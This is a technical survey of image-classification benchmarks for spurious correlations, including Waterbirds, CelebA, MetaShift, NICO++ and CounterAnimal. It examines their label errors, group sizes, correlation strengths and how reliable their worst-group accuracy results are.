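| | Original, worst group | Corrected, worst group | Difference | Source of the two figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 60.0% | 80.8% | 20.8 | Different research teams |
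| **Group DRO** | 90.6% | 94.1% | 3.5 | Jo and colleagues |
| **Jo and colleagues' method** | 90.8% | 95.1% | 4.3 | Jo and colleagues |

Their own method gives the safest comparison, because they certainly trained it on both versions, whereas the original score for group DRO may come from earlier work. A gain of about four points is also plausible given that about 7% of the group is mislabelled. ERM could gain more, since it relies more on the background and has more room to improve. But supporting a claim of a 20-point gain would require training the same network with the same settings on both versions, preferably with the correlation equally strong in both.

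The label errors nearly led to a wrong conclusion in the same paper. Jo and colleagues made a harder version of Waterbirds in which the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds at test time. They count guillemots as seabirds, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had listed them as waterfowl. Group DRO scored 91.7% on this version and 90.6% on the original, which would suggest that unfamiliar species made the task easier. But the harder version had correct labels and the original did not. With correct labels in both, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original and 91.7% on the harder version, so the wrong labels had lowered its score more than the change of species did.

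The label corrections also affect the other results on the harder version. LISA, a method that trains on blends of images, scored 89.2% on the original dataset and 79.1% on the harder one. Correcting the labels should have raised the score, so the change of species probably lowered it by more than ten points.

### Doubts that remain after the repair

The correction doesn't fix errors in CUB itself. Bird experts who checked CUB in 2015 estimated that about 4% of its species labels are wrong. Most of these errors probably do little harm in Waterbirds, because people tend to confuse similar species. A gull labeled as the wrong species of gull still has the label "waterbird". The Waterbirds label is wrong only if someone confused a waterbird with a landbird, which should be much rarer.

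The definition of a waterbird is also debatable for some species. The dataset's rule classes kingfishers as landbirds, although several of the kingfisher species in CUB catch fish. It also classes the two waterthrushes as landbirds, although they feed along streams. These labels follow the stated rule, so they are not mistakes in the same sense as the wood-pewee's label. But they make the category somewhat arbitrary, and a network has to learn which birds the makers meant to include. The backgrounds are similarly ambiguous, since a photograph of a natural lake may show a lot of wooded shore.

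Xiao and colleagues found that pasting an object onto a background can lower a network's accuracy even when the background fits the object. Every Waterbirds image is a composite, in training as well as at test, so a network can adapt to the pasting artifacts. These artifacts are also unlikely to explain an accuracy gap between two groups of the same birds on different backgrounds. But they could still help a classifier identify waterbirds without learning much about the shape of the animal. An imprecise mask may leave a thin rim of the original scene around the bird, such as blue water around a gull. A swimming duck has no visible feet and a flat lower edge at the waterline, and it keeps this outline when pasted onto a bamboo forest.

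The recipe also does not match the bird's size, lighting or posture to the scene. Many CUB photographs are close-ups, so a hummingbird can fill as much of the picture as a pelican. Most of the species are North American, and few would be found in the bamboo forests used as backgrounds. The images are therefore unrealistic even when the bird and the background are of the same type.

Gulls do spend more time near water than sparrows do, but the makers of Waterbirds chose the strength of the correlation. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model whether any water was visible in unedited CUB photographs. In one set of 500, the model detected water behind 55% of the birds labelled as waterbirds and 46% of those labelled as landbirds, far from the 95% and 5% in Waterbirds. This is only weak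 evidence about birds in general, because the set favours species that other models had misclassified, and even a small stream counted as water. But it suggests that the correlation in bird photographs can be much weaker than in Waterbirds.

The change in backgrounds between training and test data is the least realistic part of Waterbirds. Nothing in nature would move half of all waterbirds into forests while leaving the birds unchanged. The balanced test set helps measure performance on each group accurately, but it does not represent a setting where anyone would use the classifier.

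The smallest training group may also not be representative. It has 56 images to cover 46 supposed waterbird species in forests, little more than one per species, and some species may be missing entirely. Jo and colleagues designed their harder version with this problem in mind. In one group DRO model that Sagawa and colleagues trained, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest.

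Methods that compensate for the imbalance put even more weight on these few images. Reweighting by group size gives each waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land. About four of the 56 waterbirds on land are probably landbirds that were mislabelled in the original dataset, and they get the same extra weight. Discarding images until all groups are equal, as Youbi Idrissi and colleagues did, would leave only 224 of the 4,795 training images. With either method, the result depends heavily on which 56 waterbirds happened to be placed on forest backgrounds.

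### The uncorrected version in recent work

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues put their corrected dataset online in 2022, but researchers have kept using the original. In 2025, Jo and colleagues knew about the wrong labels but still used the original for their main comparison with nine other methods, reporting corrected results separately for only two. A practical reason is that most published scores are for the original, so researchers who switch to the corrected version have to rerun every method they want to compare.

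The original is also easier to find. The code page for Sagawa and colleagues' paper links to it and to WILDS, a software package that downloads it automatically. The page also includes the script that generated the dataset, but rerunning it produces different images because the random choices differ. Someone who fixed the species list and reran the script would therefore change the backgrounds along with the labels. Measuring the effect of the labels alone requires correcting them in the published files and leaving the images unchanged.

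The wrong labels have also spread to work that doesn't use the composites. Wang and colleagues studied knowledge editing, which changes a particular fact in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. They had two vision-language models classify the birds in CUB photographs as land or water birds, then used photographs that the models got wrong as corrections for the model to learn. Their list of species labels, published in October 2026, still has the eastern towhee, western meadowlark and western wood-pewee under "water".

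Here the errors are probably more concentrated than in Waterbirds. A model that correctly calls a wood-pewee a land bird is wrong according to the list, so the photograph is more likely to be kept. The model then learns something false from the edit. CUB has about 180 photographs of the three species, and the whole set contains 1,136 edits, so the affected share could be considerable. These birds usually appear on land in real photographs, which would put most of them in the group of waterbirds on land. That group is unusually large in this set, where 190 of the 208 test edits with the answer "water" have a land background.

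Most of the 190 may well be real waterbirds away from water, which are also difficult for models. But one would have to remove the three species and recalculate the scores to know how well an edited model ignores the background.

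## CelebA and the link between hair colour and gender

Unlike Waterbirds, CelebA consists of unedited photographs. This collection of celebrity faces already contained the correlation between gender and hair colour when Sagawa and colleagues adopted it as a benchmark.

### From 40 attributes to one benchmark

CelebA came out in 2015 to support research on recognizing facial features, as Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) describe in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*. It has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, and each photograph is labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as Eyeglasses, Smiling and Pointy Nose. Sagawa and colleagues used Blond_Hair as the label and Male as the spurious attribute. They kept CelebA's own split of 162,770 training, 19,867 validation and 19,962 test images, in which no person appears in more than one set.

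The correlation occurs naturally in these photographs, but researchers chose it from the 780 possible pairs of CelebA's forty attributes, and one group in this pair happens to be very small. The correlation also describes celebrities rather than people in general. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) points out that the photographs come from online media and reflect how the media present public figures.

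The groups in CelebA have nearly the same shares in training and test, unlike in Waterbirds, which has a balanced test set. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA therefore measures performance under a hypothetical shift towards the worst group, usually blond men. *ExMap* (2024) lists only 180 test images of blond men, so at an accuracy of 41.1% the standard error is almost four percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because CelebA has about 20 photographs per person and the 180 images may show only a few dozen men.

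### What gender reveals about hair colour

The training images divide as follows:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| **Not blond** | 71,629 (44.0%) | 66,874 (41.1%) |
| **Blond** | 22,880 (14.1%) | 1,387 (0.9%) |

Only 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women, so gender predicts hair colour much better for men than for women. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists both blond men and non-blond women as minority groups, but non-blond women are the largest group in the dataset.

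A classifier given only a person's gender would be most accurate if it always predicted "not blond". It would be right for 85.1% of the training images, which is no better than it would do without knowing the gender. In Waterbirds, by contrast, a classifier given only the background can reach 95%.

Gender helps a classifier predict hair colour when the hair is ambiguous. Suppose a shade counts as blond on half of the women who have it. The odds of being blond are about 15 times lower for men, so if the shade looks the same on both, it would count as blond on only about 6% of the men who have it. A classifier that minimizes its average error should then label those men "not blond".

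Some researchers change the group sizes, which also changes how useful gender is. *HSFM* (2026) uses one version with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people and another with two equally small minority groups:

| | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men | Always giving the same answer | Best rule using gender alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 71,629 | 66,874 | 22,880 | 1,387 | 85% | 85% |
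| **Balanced classes** | About 12,400 | 11,841 | 22,880 | 1,387 | 50% | About 72% |
| **Two small groups** | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 50% | 98% |

The last two columns give accuracy on the training images. Once the classes are balanced, most of the remaining women are blond, so gender alone is a workable shortcut for predicting hair colour. In the version with two small groups, each hair colour is paired mostly with one gender, as each bird type is with one background in Waterbirds, and the correlation is even stronger than in Waterbirds. All three versions use unedited photographs, but the researchers chose the strength of the correlation in the last one.

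### Why classifiers do badly on blond men

Classifiers may do badly on blond men because blond hair is the rarer class. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) counts 5.7 non-blond people for every blond one and treats this imbalance as a separate source of bias from the small number of blond men. If the imbalance were the whole explanation, classifiers should do as badly on blond women as on blond men.

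The published scores show that the standard network of Sagawa and colleagues classified blond women more accurately than blond men. It got 5.2% of test images wrong, or about 1,040, and about 106 of these showed blond men. Even if all the other errors were on blond women, it would still have classified about 62% of them correctly, compared with 41% of the blond men.

The small size of the group is harder to separate from the correlation, since both come from the shortage of blond men. A comparison with Waterbirds suggests that size is not the main problem. CelebA has 1,387 training images of blond men and Waterbirds has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, yet ERM's worst-group accuracy was lower on CelebA. This is weak evidence, because the tasks differ in other ways.

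A better test would discard non-blond men at random until 4,342 remained. Blond hair would then be equally common among men and women, so gender would no longer predict it. The same 1,387 blond men would still make up only 1.4% of the training images. If accuracy on them stayed low, the correlation could not be the reason.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) varied the strength of the correlation in CelebA. The stronger the correlation, the more a reweighted model outperformed an ERM model on the worst group, as measured by the paper's statistic K. This is evidence that the correlation is a cause of the difference, although strengthening it may also have shrunk the smallest group.

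Blond men may also be harder to classify because short hair gives a classifier fewer pixels from which to judge the colour. *Attention IoU* (2025) notes that earlier work found biases in CelebA related to hair length and the visible area of hair, neither of which is labelled. Some of the gap between men and women could therefore remain even in a perfectly balanced dataset.

There is some direct evidence that networks use the face instead of the hair. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that splits each class into an easy branch and a hard branch, depending on whether an earlier stage classified the image correctly. The hard branch for blond hair received 73.3% of the blond men. Heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the answer highlighted the eyes, cheeks and mouth for the easy branch, and the hair for the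 hard branch. But the paper shows only five images per branch, and a heatmap of a face cannot establish that the network was using gender.

*Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a model that relates images to text to find words associated with a classifier's errors. For blond hair, the words included "man" and "beard", which fits the gender explanation. They also included "blue" and "grin", which may be noise or further biases.

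### Testing group DRO with the wrong groups

Developers may suspect several spurious attributes but have no label for the one that matters. To test group DRO in this situation, Sagawa and colleagues withheld CelebA's Male attribute during training. They replaced it with Wearing Lipstick, which is related to gender, and added four distractors: Eyeglasses, Smiling, Double Chin and Oval Face.

These five attributes and the hair label give 64 possible combinations. Group DRO minimized the worst loss among these 64 groups, and Sagawa and colleagues then measured accuracy on the original four groups. The worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same strong regularization. Training with the imperfect groups therefore achieved about 84% of the improvement over ERM that the correct groups gave.

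Part of the loss may come from grouping blond people by whether they wear lipstick. Almost all blond men probably belong to the groups without lipstick, but so do blond women who are not wearing any. Training can lower the training loss on such a mixed group by improving predictions for the women but not the men. The distractors also split the data into smaller groups. Because Sagawa and colleagues made both changes at once, their separate effects are unknown.

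The result is encouraging for developers who have a good substitute for the spurious attribute. But lipstick is an unusually good substitute for gender, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when no recorded attribute is closely related to the spurious one.

### How accurate are the labels?

The paper that introduced CelebA says only that a "professional labeling company" assigned the attributes. Wu and colleagues found no description of the procedure or estimate of its accuracy, so later researchers had to check the labels.

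For *MAAD-Face* (2020), Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues had three people examine 50 images with each attribute and 50 without it. Their judgements agreed with 85% of CelebA's labels overall. Wu and colleagues ran three checks. First, two people independently labelled 1,000 random images, and their agreement measures how clear the attributes are rather than how accurate CelebA is. Second, Wu and colleagues compared CelebA's labels on 5,068 pairs of duplicates, in which the same picture of a face appears twice with different editing. Third, they estimated error rates for the 12 attributes on which their two annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time.

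| | Blond Hair | Male | Least reliable attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Terhörst and colleagues, agreement with CelebA** | 94% | 100% | Oval Face, 62% |
| **Wu and colleagues, disagreements on 1,000 images** | 101 | 23 | High Cheekbones, 512 |
| **Wu and colleagues, differing labels in 5,068 duplicate pairs** | 112 | 12 | Pointy Nose, 860 |
| **Wu and colleagues, error rate where CelebA's label is "yes"** | Not estimated | 4.2% | Goatee, 57.4% |

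The Blond Hair labels are more accurate than those for most attributes but far from perfect. The 94% in the first row corresponds to about 3 errors among the 50 images labelled blond and 3 among the 50 labelled non-blond. With so few images, the true error rate in either class could be from about 1% to 17%.

The duplicates give a more precise figure, but it probably understates the error rate. If labelling mistakes were independent, 112 differing pairs would imply that about 1% of all hair labels are wrong. But labellers could easily make the same mistake twice on an ambiguous shade, and that pair would not count as a disagreement. Disagreements are also more common among images labelled blond, about 7% of which have a duplicate labelled non-blond.

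Other audits counted images with at least one wrong label. Lingenfelter, Davis and Hand (2022), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset*, estimated that at least a third of all images have one. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) reports 15 mislabelled images in a random sample of 100. With 40 attributes, an error rate of just 1% each would be enough to affect a third of the images, so neither figure shows how often hair colour is mislabelled. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (2023) gives more specific evidence. It examines why its method fell short of perfect accuracy on CelebA and reports finding blond people labelled "non-blond".

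### Attributes without an agreed definition

Correcting the labels would require an agreed definition of each attribute, and some attributes don't have one. Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on High Cheekbones, Pointy Nose and Oval Face about as often as if they had tossed coins. They disagreed three times even on Eyeglasses, over glasses pushed up onto people's heads. A written rule could settle those three cases, but it is less clear what rule would define high cheekbones.

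Hair colour is somewhere between these extremes. The annotators disagreed about Brown Hair on 284 of the 1,000 images, nearly three times as often as about Blond Hair. Dark blond shades into light brown, lighting changes how both look, and many people dye their hair. The annotators also saw only cropped faces, which may have hidden some of the hair. Sagawa and colleagues call the other class "dark" hair, but it contains everyone without the blond label, which presumably includes people who are grey, bald or wearing a hat.

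Oval Face, one of the distractors in the imperfect-groups test, is among the attributes with near-random agreement. Group DRO can probably tolerate this noise because a random split leaves the proportions of men and women in each group roughly unchanged. Noise in the hair label is more serious because that label defines the correct answer.

### What wrong labels do to a small group

The audits contain almost no information about blond men. Men make up 5.7% of the people labelled blond, so a random sample of 50 such images would include about three men. The overall error rate for blond hair is therefore mostly an error rate for blond women.

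A few labelling mistakes in a large group can make up much of a small one. If the labellers mistakenly marked just 1% of the non-blond men as blond, the group of blond men would contain almost 700 wrong images, about half of its current size.

Errors in the gender label could have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues' annotators rejected the label on 21 of 500 images marked male. If 4.2% of the "men" in the training set were really women, and these women were blond as often as the other women, they would account for roughly 700 of the 1,387 "blond men". This estimate is probably too high, since Terhörst and colleagues found no errors in this attribute, though they checked only 50 images labelled male. But the calculation shows that a fairly accurate gender label can still leave the smallest group unreliable.

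Labelling a brown-haired man as blond lowers the measured accuracy of a classifier that recognizes his hair colour correctly. Labelling a blond woman as male probably raises measured accuracy, because classifiers recognize blond hair more accurately in women. In a test group of 180 images, nine wrong labels can change measured accuracy by up to five percentage points.

Reweighting amplifies such errors, as it does in Waterbirds, because each image labelled as a blond man gets about 52 times the weight of one labelled as a non-blond woman. Methods without group labels often select images on which a first model has a high loss, assuming these belong to minority groups. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that mislabelled images also have a high loss, so such methods select them too. They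 found that even a method designed for noisy labels did considerably worse when the noise was concentrated in minority groups. The audits don't show whether CelebA's errors are concentrated in this way.

### Should researchers still use CelebA?

Bell and colleagues hold the "firm view that CelebA should not be used for benchmarking". They object to the Male attribute, for which an outside annotator sorted every person into one of two genders by appearance. They argue that building a standard test on these labels reinforces ideas that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* adds that there is little documentation of who assigned the labels or how they resolved unclear cases. It proposes self-identified gender as a basis for future work.

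This objection is separate from whether the dataset measures anything useful. CelebA passed the validity tests that Bell and colleagues set for benchmarks, and they used it in their own experiments.

There are also reasons to keep using CelebA. Its images are real and nobody arranged its correlation, which is true of few common image benchmarks. The gender labels let researchers detect a failure on blond men that average accuracy would hide. The standard task also doesn't ask a model to predict gender, and a model can't score well if it depends on gender.

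These reasons justify recording information about the people in a test set, but not necessarily CelebA's labels. A dataset in which people described themselves could reveal the same unequal errors without relying on a stranger's guess about their gender. The practical argument for CelebA is the large number of published scores on it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still includes it, while acknowledging that its labels are inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

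### Other collections of faces

Other face datasets use the same idea but create the correlation by selecting images. bFFHQ draws on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of high-resolution portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The label is whether a person is young or old, and the spurious attribute is gender. In the training images, nearly all the young people are women and nearly all the old people are men. Each gender therefore strongly predicts an age group, whereas in CelebA only being male strongly predicts hair colour.

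UTKFace is a general collection of faces with labels for age, gender and ethnicity. To make it a shortcut benchmark, researchers choose a training subset in which, for example, ethnicity or age predicts gender. The photographs in both datasets are real, but the strength of the correlation reflects this selection rather than how often the combinations occur in the original collection. Both datasets also rely on gender labels that the people in the photographs did not choose, so replacing CelebA with either would not answer Bell and colleagues' objection.

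## Photographs sorted by context

CelebA's photographs came with gender labels, so researchers only had to choose how to use them. Other collections have labels for the scene or the objects in it, so researchers can put some contexts in the training set and others in the test set without editing any picture. This works only if the labels are correct and describe something that affects the classifier.

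### How MetaShift measures a change of context

Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, started from Visual Genome, a collection of 113,018 everyday photographs whose annotations list the objects in each picture and the relations between them. MetaShift uses only the presence of an object, so a photograph counts as "cat with sofa" if it shows both, even if the cat is nowhere near the sofa. Liang and Zou processed one class at a time:

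1. Take all photographs of the class, such as cats, and form a subset for each other tag, such as "cat with sofa" or "cat with sink". Discard subsets with too few images, for example fewer than 25.
2. Make each subset a node in a graph. Connect two nodes with a weight equal to the overlap between their subsets, and drop the weakest connections.
3. Give every node a position, so that strongly connected nodes lie close together. The straight-line distance between two nodes measures the shift between their contexts.
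4. Choose some subsets for training and others for testing, and remove from the training set any photograph that is in both.

The overlap is the number of shared images divided by the size of the smaller subset:

$$\text{overlap}(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}$$

If 100 photographs show a cat with a sink, 40 show a cat with a faucet, and 30 of these show both, the overlap is 30/40, or 0.75. The positions x then minimize

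$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$$

where A_ij is the weight between nodes i and j, so it is costly to place two heavily connected nodes far apart. The positions must also have a fixed spread, because otherwise every node could sit at the same point.

This produced 12,868 subsets for 410 classes, averaging about 200 images each. Most contexts are objects, but 37 are general settings, such as "indoor" or "rainy", and 114 are attributes, such as colours. Fewer than 2% of the possible combinations of class and context had enough photographs to form a subset.

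To test the distance, Liang and Zou trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs. In the training photographs, the cats always appeared with a sofa or a bed, while the dogs' contexts varied. The test set was 129 photographs of dogs with shelves.

| Contexts of the training dogs | Distance from "dog with shelf" | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cabinet, bed** | 0.44 | 84.4% |
| **Bag, box** | 0.71 | 60.5% |
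| **Bench, bike** | 1.12 | 35.7% |
| **Boat, surfboard** | 1.43 | 24.0% |

Accuracy falls as the distance grows, but unfamiliar contexts can't be the whole reason, since 24% is far below chance. In the last row, every training cat is with furniture and every training dog is with a boat or a surfboard. A classifier can fit these images by calling anything indoors a cat, but it will then misclassify the dogs with shelves. In the first row, beds appear with both animals, so this shortcut is less useful. The distance doesn't capture this difference because it compares dogs only with other dogs. The test set also contains no cats, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 100%.

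Distances are not comparable between classes either. At a distance of about 1.4, ERM's accuracy was 24.0% on dogs, 70.2% on trucks in a task with buses, and 72.9% on horses in a task with elephants.

### Cats indoors and dogs outdoors

Liang and Zou's other cats-and-dogs task has four groups, one for each combination of animal and setting, as in Waterbirds. Most training cats are indoors and most training dogs are outdoors. The training set always has 1,700 images, of which cats outdoors and dogs indoors together make up 204 (12%), 102 (6%) or 17 (1%). The test set has 576 images, 144 per group.

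| Worst-group accuracy | 12% minority | 6% minority | 1% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 71.5% | 70.1% | 56.2% |
| **IRM** | 72.9% | 71.5% | 52.8% |
| **Group DRO** | 70.1% | 71.5% | 57.6% |
| **CORAL** | 66.7% | 69.4% | 59.7% |
| **CDANN** | 75.0% | 70.1% | 62.5% |

CORAL and CDANN both train the network to represent images from different contexts in similar ways. Liang and Zou conclude that the four methods typically do better than ERM on the worst group, but this holds in only 7 of the 12 comparisons. With 144 test images in a group, the standard error of its accuracy is about four percentage points. In the middle column, the best and worst methods differ by three photographs. Liang and Zou acknowledge that the ERM code also oversampled images from small groups. This makes it more like reweighting than ordinary training.

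A different version has become common since. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, used 2,276 training images of cats and dogs. They give the sizes of the largest and smallest groups, and the other two follow approximately from their measures of imbalance:

| | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| **Cats** | 789 | 196 |
| **Dogs** | About 510 | About 780 |

About 31% of the images here go against the usual pairing. A classifier that used only the setting would be right 69% of the time, compared with 95% in Waterbirds, so the shortcut is much less useful.

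A third version, in *Discover and Cure* (2023), uses individual objects again. The training set has 611 cats with sofas or beds and 512 dogs with benches or bikes, and the test set shows both animals with shelves. Adding cats to the test set means it is no longer one-sided. But the training set has no minority groups, so methods that give such groups more weight have no examples to upweight. A score "on MetaShift" can therefore refer to any of several tasks of very different difficulty.

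### NICO and NICO++

NICO, an earlier collection, has 190 sets of images across 19 classes, gathered by typing phrases into search engines. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to 80 classes, half of them animals. Each image has a class label and a context label. All classes share ten contexts, such as water and grass, and each class has ten more of its own.

Zhang and colleagues searched for over 32,000 combinations of class name and context, such as "dog sitting on grass". They downloaded more than a million images and kept the 232,400 that two annotators both accepted. More than three quarters of the downloads failed this check, so the search phrases alone would have been poor labels.

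Every class in NICO++ appears in every common context, so the context is a weak predictor of the class, and NICO++ was not originally a shortcut dataset. Zhang and colleagues wanted the images to change greatly between training and test while the relation between image and label stayed the same. They reason that if a circle means class A in training and class B at test, no method can learn the test rule from the training data.

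Later researchers turn NICO++ into a shortcut dataset by selecting images so that context predicts class. Jiang and colleagues merged the classes into six broad ones, such as mammals, birds and plants, and paired each with one of six contexts in 95% of the images. Their network correctly classified 86.7% of images whose context matched their class and 75.1% of the others. The photographs are real, but the correlation is as strong and as neatly one-to-one as in the pasted datasets.

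Yang and colleagues instead kept 60 separate classes and six contexts, which gives 360 groups with up to 50 test images each. With this many small groups, the lowest score is partly due to chance. A model that was truly 85% accurate in every group would typically score only about 70% on its lowest-scoring group.

### Searching for contexts that mislead models

In MetaShift and NICO++, people chose contexts that were easy to name or search for, but these contexts may not mislead a classifier. Two datasets from 2023 and 2024 address this issue more directly.

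The BigML group at UCLA selected photographs from ImageNet to make SpuCoAnimals, which is meant to capture correlations as they occur in real pictures. It has four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dog breeds and big dog breeds. Each class appears against two kinds of background, giving eight groups. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) reports these results:

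| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 80.3% | 8.3% |
| **Group DRO** | 50.7% | 36.7% |
| **Balancing the groups** | 49.9% | 41.1% |

Guessing among four classes would give 25% accuracy, so ERM's 8.3% suggests that the backgrounds mislead it. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points but lowered average accuracy by 30.

The dog classes also have backgrounds that may be relevant, because a dog's size is hard to judge from a photograph without something to compare it with. A sofa or a doorway can be fair evidence that the dog is small. Some later work uses only the dog half of the dataset. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025), for example, describes SpuCoAnimals as having two categories, big dogs and small dogs.

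Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, let a model's own errors choose the contexts. They studied CLIP, a family of models that learn from captioned pictures on the web and classify a photograph by finding the label text that fits it best. Earlier robustness tests had mostly targeted models trained on ImageNet, which may have learned different shortcuts. Wang and colleagues made their dataset, CounterAnimal, in four steps:

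1. Download the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings.
2. Remove photographs that are mislabelled or damaged, that show more than one kind of animal, or in which the animal is hidden or small.
3. Label the background by hand, using 14 options such as snow, grass, sky and tree.
4. Measure one CLIP model's accuracy on each background. Keep the animal if accuracy varies by more than five points, with the best background as the "easy" group and the worst as the "hard" group.

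The result has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees. Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard group:

| | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model that chose the groups** | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| **Same network, different training data** | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
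| **Same data, network with finer image patches** | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| **Larger network, carefully filtered data** | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

Some of the first model's drop comes from selection, because that model was used to choose the backgrounds. Suppose an animal has three backgrounds with 150 photographs each, and the model's true accuracy is 70% on all of them. Its measured accuracy on the best and worst backgrounds will still differ by about six points on average, enough to pass the five-point threshold. Chance cannot explain drops of 20 points or more, but it does make the first model look worse than it is.

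Wang and colleagues also found that ImageNet models were less affected than CLIP models, and concluded that CLIP isn't always the more robust of the two. *From What to How* (2025) found the opposite, that CLIP resists spurious cues better than linear classifiers do. Both results may be right, since a model tends to look worse on contexts that researchers chose by studying models of its own kind. Wang and colleagues say they biased their selection towards CLIP, while some of the test images in *From What to How* came from a list of 50 known artifacts in ImageNet.

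This selection rule also makes it risky to call the groups "common" and "uncommon". *SwordBench* (2026) uses those names, trains on the first group and tests on the second, and describes the groups as typical and atypical habitats. Wang and colleagues sorted the backgrounds by CLIP's accuracy, however, so the "uncommon" group includes ordinary scenes such as a vulture in a tree.

### When the animal changes with its background

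Errors attributed to the background in CounterAnimal may come from the animal's appearance, which can change with the background. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree usually has them folded. Flamingos in the easy group are in water, and those in the hard group are in the sky, presumably flying. A dung beetle on someone's hand is probably closer to the camera than one on the ground.

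Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to separate the two. Their method hides each region of an image from a CLIP model and measures how much this weakens the image's match with the model's answer. They counted an error as background-driven if the most important regions were in the background. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the share of those errors that were background-driven was similar, at 6.2% and 7.3%. Background-driven errors therefore account for less than 1.5 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. Confusion between similar classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, was much more common.

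These figures probably understate the role of the background. Grass could change a close decision from jaguar to cheetah even if the model drew most of its evidence from the animal, and the method would count this as an error about the animal. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used masks to isolate the object, which raised accuracy on every dataset tested, including CounterAnimal. Backgrounds therefore probably cause some of the errors. But one version of the masking method also crops the picture to the object and enlarges it, which could raise accuracy by itself.

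One remedy is to keep the object and change only its background. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object into 20 backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, hardly at all for some classes and by more than 50 points for others. This method holds the object roughly constant, but the photographs are edited, and the editing may cause some of the drop in accuracy.

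Another remedy is to use real photographs that leave out the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* provides a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with pictures for 100 classes that show only the misleading cue, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird or a jet of water without a fireboat. If a classifier still gives "hummingbird" a high score, the bird's pose cannot be the reason. These pictures reveal a cue strong enough to trigger a label by itself, but not one that only affects the choice between similar animals.

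### Contexts that make little difference

A dataset can also label a context that a classifier doesn't use. Bell and colleagues deliberately built such a dataset from images of animals and plants in Asia and Europe, with the region as the attribute. A simple classifier trained on a network's features did no better than chance at telling the regions apart, so the region offered no usable shortcut, however strongly it correlated with the class.

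K, their measure of how much reweighting improves on ERM in the worst group, was 0.22 on this control set and 1.32 on Waterbirds. It was 0.18 on the indoor and outdoor cats and dogs, lower than on the control. ERM's accuracy differed between the groups of cats and dogs, but the correlation between animal and setting doesn't seem to be the main reason. The animals may be smaller or harder to see in some settings.

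NICO++ had a K of −0.47, so reweighting made the worst group slightly worse. In the version that Bell and colleagues used, some groups have no training images, so reweighting cannot help them. The negative K therefore doesn't show that the contexts in NICO++ are harmless.

Even a clearly visible context may not affect a model's predictions. Liang and Zou removed all images of cats with faucets from a training set, and the model still recognized 98.1% of cats with faucets. *SpurLens* (2025) had a language model propose 32 possible cues for each of 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on several models that accept both images and text. For the indigo bunting, a blue songbird, the strongest cue made no difference to one model and a difference of at most 6.7 points to the others. For the American alligator, the strongest cue was lily pads for one model, with a gap of 24.7 points, and turtles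 for another, with a gap of 4.0. Contexts that mislead one model may therefore not mislead another.

Cues that have already caused a model to make errors, like those in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, are more likely to matter. The best large model tested on the paper's questions scored 37.9%.

### Small groups and wrong labels

The rarest combinations are the hardest to collect in unedited photographs, and a shortcut test needs them most. In the 1% version of Liang and Zou's task, only 17 minority images represent both cats outdoors and dogs indoors, so a few odd pictures can change what a model learns from them. In NICO++, Yang and colleagues used combinations with fewer than 75 images only for validation and testing. This makes use of the scarce images, but it tests whether a model can handle a combination it has never seen, which is a different problem from a misleading correlation.

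Contexts also overlap. The six that Yang and colleagues use from NICO++ are autumn, dim, grass, outdoor, rock and water. A photograph of a dog on a lawn in October could fit at least three of these, and its single label may only reflect the search phrase used to find it. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with their 14 backgrounds and left out photographs that were hard to assign.

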